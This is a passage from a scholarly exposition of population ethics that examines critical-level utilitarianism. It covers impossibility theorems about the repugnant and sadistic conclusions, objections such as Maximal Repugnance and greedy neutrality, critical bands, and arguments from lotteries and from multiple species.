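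In outline, the proof starts with a very large population at a high level. Adding one bad life makes almost no difference, so the outcome remains about as good as if everyone were at the high level. Adding a far larger number of people at a low positive level instead makes the outcome about as good as if everyone were at the low level. A principle in this class avoids the repugnant conclusion only if γ is positive or the weights are bounded. If γ is positive, we can choose the high level above γ and the low level below it. If the weights are bounded, further growth in numbers eventually counts for almost nothing, so the outcome with the higher level is better. In both cases, adding the bad life is better than adding the people at the low positive level.

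Sider's geometrism escapes this theorem because it violates the limit property. Some principles based only on the well-being of the worst-off person also escape it, but none of these exceptions is attractive. The theorem weakens the case against existence independence, because within the large class of principles it covers, someone who gives up existence independence to avoid the repugnant conclusion still has to accept the added-people form of that conclusion.

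Sakamoto shows that exceptions exist outside the class, even among rankings that satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and a preference for transfers from the better off to the worse off. His principle adds two quantities. The first increases with total utility but has an upper limit. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's utility, replaced with zero if anyone's life is neutral or bad. If the upper limit is 1, ten people at utility 100 have a value of about 101, while no number of people at utility 1 can reach 2, so the principle avoids the repugnant conclusion. It also avoids the added-people sadistic conclusion, because adding bad lives always makes the second quantity zero, while adding good lives never reduces it from a positive value to zero.

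But adding one person with a neutral life to the ten people at 100 lowers the value from about 101 to about 1. Sakamoto points out that a single such person could ruin a galactic utopia of trillions, so he regards the principle as unacceptable.

He also proves that some fragility of this kind is unavoidable. Under his continuity condition, if a ranking avoids the added-people sadistic conclusion, adding one person at zero must be exactly as good as adding any number of people at zero. Suppose that raising the original ten people from 100 to 200 could make up for adding one person at zero. It would then also make up for adding 1,991 people at zero, which would bring the average to 2,000/2,001, just below 1. Equalizing everyone's well-being and then raising it to 1 would improve the outcome further, so 2,001 people at 1 would be better than ten people at 100. A ranking can therefore avoid the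 repugnant conclusion only if, for some populations, no improvement in the lives of the existing people can compensate for adding one person at zero.

Another of Sakamoto's theorems is less favourable to Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson. Existence independence, together with mild conditions and the existence of at least one critical level, entails the *weak repugnant conclusion*, which says that there is some fixed level of well-being such that any given population, however well off, is worse than a large enough population at that level. With α = 2, for example, a population of any given size at 1,000 is worse than a large enough population at 3. How bad this is depends on how good a life at 3 is, and therefore on the value of α.

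Most of these theorems assume a complete ranking. Arrhenius acknowledges that his proof fails without this assumption, but he doubts that a theory concerned only with well-being could explain why a population with very high well-being and one with very low well-being should be incomparable. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *Population ethics with thresholds*, study a class of incomplete rankings and identify which avoid the repugnant and sadistic conclusions. Sakamoto's proof about neutral lives does not require completeness, so leaving some populations unranked is not enough to avoid its result.

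## Objections to a positive critical level

Critical-level utilitarianism with a positive α avoids the repugnant conclusion but still implies the weak version, because enough lives just above the critical level outweigh any population of excellent lives. Suppose that α is 10. Ten people at 100 have a value of 10 × 90 = 900, and 901 people at 11 have a value of 901, so the larger population is better. If the people in the larger population were at 10.01 instead, there would have to be more than 90,000 of them for it to be better.

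If lives at 11 are decent, many people who reject Parfit's conclusion could accept that enough of them are better than ten superb ones. If they contain only slightly more good than bad, the critical level does little to avoid that conclusion. A defender can raise α until the lives just above it are clearly good, but then a wider range of good lives make a history worse when added. With α = 50, adding someone at 49 makes a history worse, and the sadistic conclusion applies even to lives that good.

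Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, turns this tension into an objection he calls Maximal Repugnance. Two lives might differ only in that the second has one gumdrop's worth less pleasure and one hangnail's worth more pain, and this could be enough to put the first at 10.01 and the second at 9.99. If α = 10, ten people at 100 are worse than 90,001 people with the first life, and ten people at −100, whose value is −1,100, are better than 110,001 people with the second. The first result is hard to accept if a life at about 10 is mediocre, and the second is hard to accept if such a life is good. Thornley argues that at least one of these results will be implausible wherever the level lies.

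It also follows that one person at 10.01 is better than any number of people at 9.99. Thornley finds this especially odd when the lives are long and turbulent, because a hangnail should hardly matter among "soaring highs and crushing lows". A defender can reply that the hangnail and the gumdrop hardly matter on this view either, since the two lives differ in value by only 0.02. The total view has the same two consequences at zero, where an equally small change can turn a barely good life into a barely bad one. So neither objection is a reason to prefer the total view to a positive critical level.

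### Is some repugnance unavoidable?

In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson (2021) argue that every plausible principle implies some version of the repugnant conclusion, so principles should not be required to avoid it. The usual definition compares two populations with nobody in common. But any real choice leaves some people unaffected, if only the dead, and Spears and Budolfson see no reason why the presence of unaffected people should make a repugnant choice acceptable.

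Once we include unaffected people, the average view no longer avoids the repugnant conclusion. Suppose that ten people live at −10 whatever we do, and that we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at 0.000001. The overall average is −0.5 in the first case and about −0.01 in the second, so the average view favours adding the 10,000 lives barely worth living. The total view favours adding the ten people at 9.

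Spears and Budolfson prove that a large class of principles has an even worse implication, that it can be better to add people with terrible lives and many people whose lives are barely worth living than to add people with excellent lives. Their theorem assumes that a principle meets at least one of two conditions on populations in which everyone is equally well off. One is that a larger population at a higher positive level is better than a smaller one at a lower positive level. The other is that any number of good lives is better than any number of bad lives. Critical-level utilitarianism with a positive α violates both, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Adding unaffected people doesn't bring back the repugnant conclusion either, because existence independence lets us remove them from both sides of the comparison.

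Spears and Budolfson broaden the definition again to cover critical-level utilitarianism, this time including tiny gains for people who exist anyway. Suppose we must create either ten people at 100 or ten people at −100, and the second option also gives an extra 0.01 to each of 200,001 other people. Creating the terrible lives instead of the excellent ones lowers total wellbeing by 2,000, but the small gains add up to 2,000.01, so the second option is better under critical-level utilitarianism. The value of α makes no difference, because both options contain the same number of people.

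This last case raises the problem of adding up small benefits, which any additive principle faces even when the population is fixed. Blackorby and colleagues can also distinguish it from the repugnant conclusion, because they hold that nobody gains by being created, whereas the 200,001 people each gain something. Someone can consistently hold that small benefits to existing people add up to something important and that extra lives barely worth living do not.

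The argument is more effective against a positive critical level, whose main purpose was to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Spears and Budolfson observe that someone could adopt the critical-level family for its independence property without deciding whether the level is zero or positive. Anyone who comes to think that some repugnance is unavoidable has less reason to choose a positive level and accept the sadistic conclusion that follows from it.

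### Better off, more numerous and ranked lower

With α = 10, three people at 5 have a value of −15, and one person at 1 has a value of −9. Critical-level utilitarianism ranks the three people below the one, although the three are equally well off and each has a better life than the single person. Arrhenius objects that this comparison should be easy. Population ethics is usually difficult because the quality and quantity of well-being conflict, but here the average and the total both favour the three.

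He suggests a case in which having children makes people's lives better, and the children are also better off than their parents would have been without them. Suppose that the critical level is 10, and that a person would live at 1 without a child, but parent and child would both live at 5. The parent gains 4, but the child's life contributes −5, so the value falls from −9 to −10. Spears and Budolfson consider a preference for a smaller and worse-off population even more extreme than the original repugnant conclusion.

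A defender can argue that the three people's larger total counts in their favour only if every good life adds to the value of the world, and with a positive critical level some good lives do not. The principle does give weight to their higher quality of life. Raising the single person from 1 to 5 improves the value from −9 to −5, but adding two more lives at 5 lowers it to −15.

The conflict also arises only when the better-off population's average utility is below the critical level, α. A population's value equals its total utility multiplied by (1 − α/average), so if its average is above α and both its total and its average are higher than another population's, its value is higher too. Arrhenius's impossibility theorem doesn't depend on this objection, since its dominance condition applies only to populations of equal size.

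The case of the parent is harder to answer. Nobody is worse off if the child is born, and the parent is better off, yet the principle implies that the birth makes the world worse. Blackorby and colleagues accept that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, as when a couple has a child with a well-being level of 40 instead of a different child with a level of 60. But in that example the better outcome contains a better life, while here it contains only the parent, who is worse off than if the child had been born. The implication is easier to accept if α is low, because it then applies only to people whose lives are poor.

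### From a single level to a band

The axioms leave the value of α open, and the philosopher John Broome complained in 1992 that a single critical level is hard to identify and to justify. Bossert and colleagues recount that Blackorby and Donaldson replied the same year by proposing an interval of levels. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson developed the idea in *Quasi-orderings and population ethics* (1996), building on a suggestion of Parfit's, and later called the interval a critical band.

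To compare populations of different sizes using a band, we calculate each one's value at every critical level c in the band. One population is at least as good as the other if its value is at least as high at every c. If each has the higher value at some c, the two are unranked. Populations of the same size are ranked as before, since c cancels out.

Thornley compares a population of one person at 5 with a population of three people at 2. If c is 0, their values are 5 and 6, so the larger population is better. If c is 4, the values are 1 and −6, so the smaller one is better. A band from 0 to 4 therefore leaves them unranked. The smaller population has the higher value whenever c is above 0.5, so a band from 1 to 4 would rank it higher.

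A band of critical levels from 0 to 10 removes several of the rankings that critics find unacceptable. Comparing two populations at c = 0 and c = 10 is enough, because the difference between their values changes at a constant rate as c rises.

| First population | Second population | Values at c = 0 | Values at c = 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | 2,000 people at 1 | 1,000 and 2,000 | 900 and −18,000 | Unranked |
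| 1 person at −30 | 10 people at 5 | −30 and 50 | −40 and −50 | Unranked |
| 3 people at 5 | 1 person at 1 | 15 and 1 | −15 and −9 | Unranked |

With a band of critical levels, adding one person at −30 is no longer better than adding ten people at 5, but the two options are now unranked. Most critics wanted adding the ten people to rank as better.

When a band includes both of its ends, only additions strictly between them are unranked. Suppose that the band runs from 0 to 2. Adding a person at 2 changes the value by 2 − c, which is positive for every c below 2 and zero at 2. The larger population is therefore at least as good at every level in the band and better at some, so the addition is an improvement. By the same reasoning, adding a person at 0 makes things worse.

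Bossert and colleagues note that many writers had overlooked this, and that the confusion goes back to some wording in the 1996 paper. Several philosophers use a slightly different rule, often called critical-range utilitarianism, which ranks one population above another of a different size only if its value is strictly higher at every critical level c in the interval. Under that rule, adding a life at an endpoint included in the interval leaves the original and enlarged populations unranked. The two rules coincide only when the interval excludes both endpoints. Bossert and colleagues favour such an interval, arguing that if adding a life at some level is neither good nor bad, the same should be true at levels very close to it.

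### Greedy neutrality

A band seems to capture the common intuition that adding a person is neither good nor bad for a wide range of levels of well-being. Broome discusses this intuition in *Weighing Lives* (2004). He found it attractive but eventually gave it up, mainly because of what he called greedy neutrality.

Suppose the band of critical levels runs from 0 to 10, one person lives at 20, and adding a second person at 5 would lower the first to 17. With a critical level of 0, the addition raises total value from 20 to 22. With a critical level of 10, it lowers total value from 10 to 2. The outcomes are therefore unranked, so the change is not worse, even though it consists of a loss to an existing person and a supposedly neutral addition. Rabinowicz (2009) reports in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* that Broome thinks a bad thing and a neutral thing should together be bad.

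Adding enough people can cancel any loss. If the first person falls from 20 to −100 and we add 25 people at 5, the result is not worse, because the total rises from 20 to 25. Neutral additions can also cancel gains. Raising the first person from 17 to 20 is an improvement by itself, but not if we also add someone at 5, because at c = 10 the value falls from 7 to 5.

A narrower band reduces the problem but does not remove it. With a band from 4 to 6, adding one person at 5 no longer cancels the fall from 20 to 17, but adding four people at that level does.

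Rabinowicz defends the intuition, and according to Thornley, he and some others are willing to accept greedy neutrality. They can say that an unranked addition is not the same as an addition with no weight. Adding a person could not cancel a loss if it left the world exactly as good as before, but a band never implies that it does. This explains why the cancelling happens, but it doesn't make it easier to believe that creating 25 people with modestly good lives can prevent the ruin of someone's life from making things worse.

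Thornley strengthens the objection by considering lives that contain a little happiness and nothing bad. Suppose these lives have a welfare level of 1. With a band from 0 to 10, a population of ten wonderful lives at 100 and 223 mildly pleasant lives at 1 is not better than a population of ten awful lives at −100. At c = 10, the first has a value of 900 − 2,007 = −1,107, and the second has a value of −1,100.

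Moving the band doesn't avoid the problem, because any band includes levels above or below zero. A life can reach a positive level with only good things in it, or a negative level with only bad things in it. If the band includes negative levels, some lives of pure suffering can cancel badness in the same way.

Broome also doubts that adding a person could make two outcomes incomparable. In the usual examples of incomparability, different values clash, as with Sartre's student, who is torn between patriotism and love of his family. Adding a person only produces more of whatever value people have. He thinks that appealing to incomparability without explaining it "seems a fudge" (quoted by Rabinowicz). This is a serious difficulty for anyone whose reason for adopting a band is that no single level can be justified. Not knowing which level is right is a reason to be uncertain about the ranking,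 but it doesn't show that the ranking has gaps.

Broome's remaining argument concerns the edges of the band, which are presumably vague. Suppose it is indeterminate whether adding someone at 10 is an improvement, but definite that adding someone at 5 makes things neither better nor worse. Since adding someone at 10 is better than adding someone at 5, it definitely doesn't make things worse. Broome holds that this case is impossible, because if it is indeterminate whether x is better than y, it must also be indeterminate whether y is better than x. Rabinowicz remarks that few people have accepted this principle.

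Broome interprets the interval as indeterminacy about where the critical level lies. On this interpretation, it is indeterminate whether the fall from 20 to 17 and the addition at 5 together make things worse. That is a little more plausible than definitely denying that they do, but Thornley thinks the choice of interpretation makes no significant difference to his objections.

Thornley prefers to locate the incomparability within individual lives. A turbulent life and a drab life may be incomparable because there is no exact rate at which happiness makes up for suffering. A critical band cannot explain this, since the critical level c cancels out when we compare populations of the same size. Suppose the weight on happiness can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on suffering. A life with 8 units of happiness and 7 of suffering then has a value between −1 and 2, so adding it is neither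 good nor bad. A life with some happiness and no suffering has a positive value at every weight, so adding it is always good and cannot cancel out an improvement elsewhere. Thornley's proposal therefore avoids greedy neutrality for such lives. But it also implies that enough lives with a tiny amount of happiness and no suffering outweigh any population of wonderful lives, and a positive critical level was attractive because it avoided this conclusion.

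### Back to a single level

A further argument against bands comes from choices under risk. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, consider lotteries over populations. Suppose that a fair coin determines who will exist, and that everyone who exists lives at 5:

- In lottery P, heads produces Ann, Bob and Carl, and tails produces Ann alone.
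- In lottery Q, heads produces Ann and Bob, and tails produces Ann and Carl.

Ann is certain to exist in both lotteries, and Bob and Carl each have a one-half chance of existing. Lederman and colleagues assume that two lotteries are equally good if they give each possible person the same chance of existing and the same prospects if they do exist. So P and Q are equally good. Raising Bob's level in P from 5 to 6 makes P better, because Bob's prospects improve and nobody else's change.

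With a band from 0 to 10, however, neither possible outcome of P can be ranked against either possible outcome of Q. At c = 0, the outcomes of P have values of 16 and 5, and both outcomes of Q have a value of 10. At c = 10, the values are −14 and −5 for P and −10 for Q. P's larger population is therefore better than either outcome of Q at c = 0 but worse at c = 10, while Ann alone is worse at c = 0 but better at c = 10.

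A band of critical levels conflicts with Negative Dominance, the condition that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is at least as good as some possible outcome of the other. Lederman and colleagues prove that, given their other assumptions about risk, adding Negative Dominance reduces any band to a single critical level. The result does not determine whether that level is positive.

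They list several ways to resist the argument, including giving up Negative Dominance, rejecting on egalitarian grounds the condition about individual prospects, and denying that we can learn how to rank outcomes by thinking about lotteries. They find it hard to see what could make P better when none of its outcomes is at least as good as any of Q's. But a defender of bands can answer that P is better for Bob and no worse for anyone else. That seems a good enough reason to prefer P, and someone who accepts it can reject Negative Dominance and keep the band.

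Those who return to a single level must also decide whether it applies to every species. Williamson (2021), in *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism*, argues that both answers cause problems, and that the difficulty extends to some critical ranges. If one level applies to all species, the short life of a mouse may fall below a level chosen with humans in mind, even if it goes well. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson prefer a higher level for humans, who can care about their own past and future. But if the level for mice is zero, a large enough population of mice with lives barely worth living is better than any population of flourishing humans. If it is positive, one human with a life not worth living is better than a large enough population of mice with lives worth living. Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, prove that whenever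 the two levels differ and neither is negative, critical-level utilitarianism implies exactly one of these conclusions.
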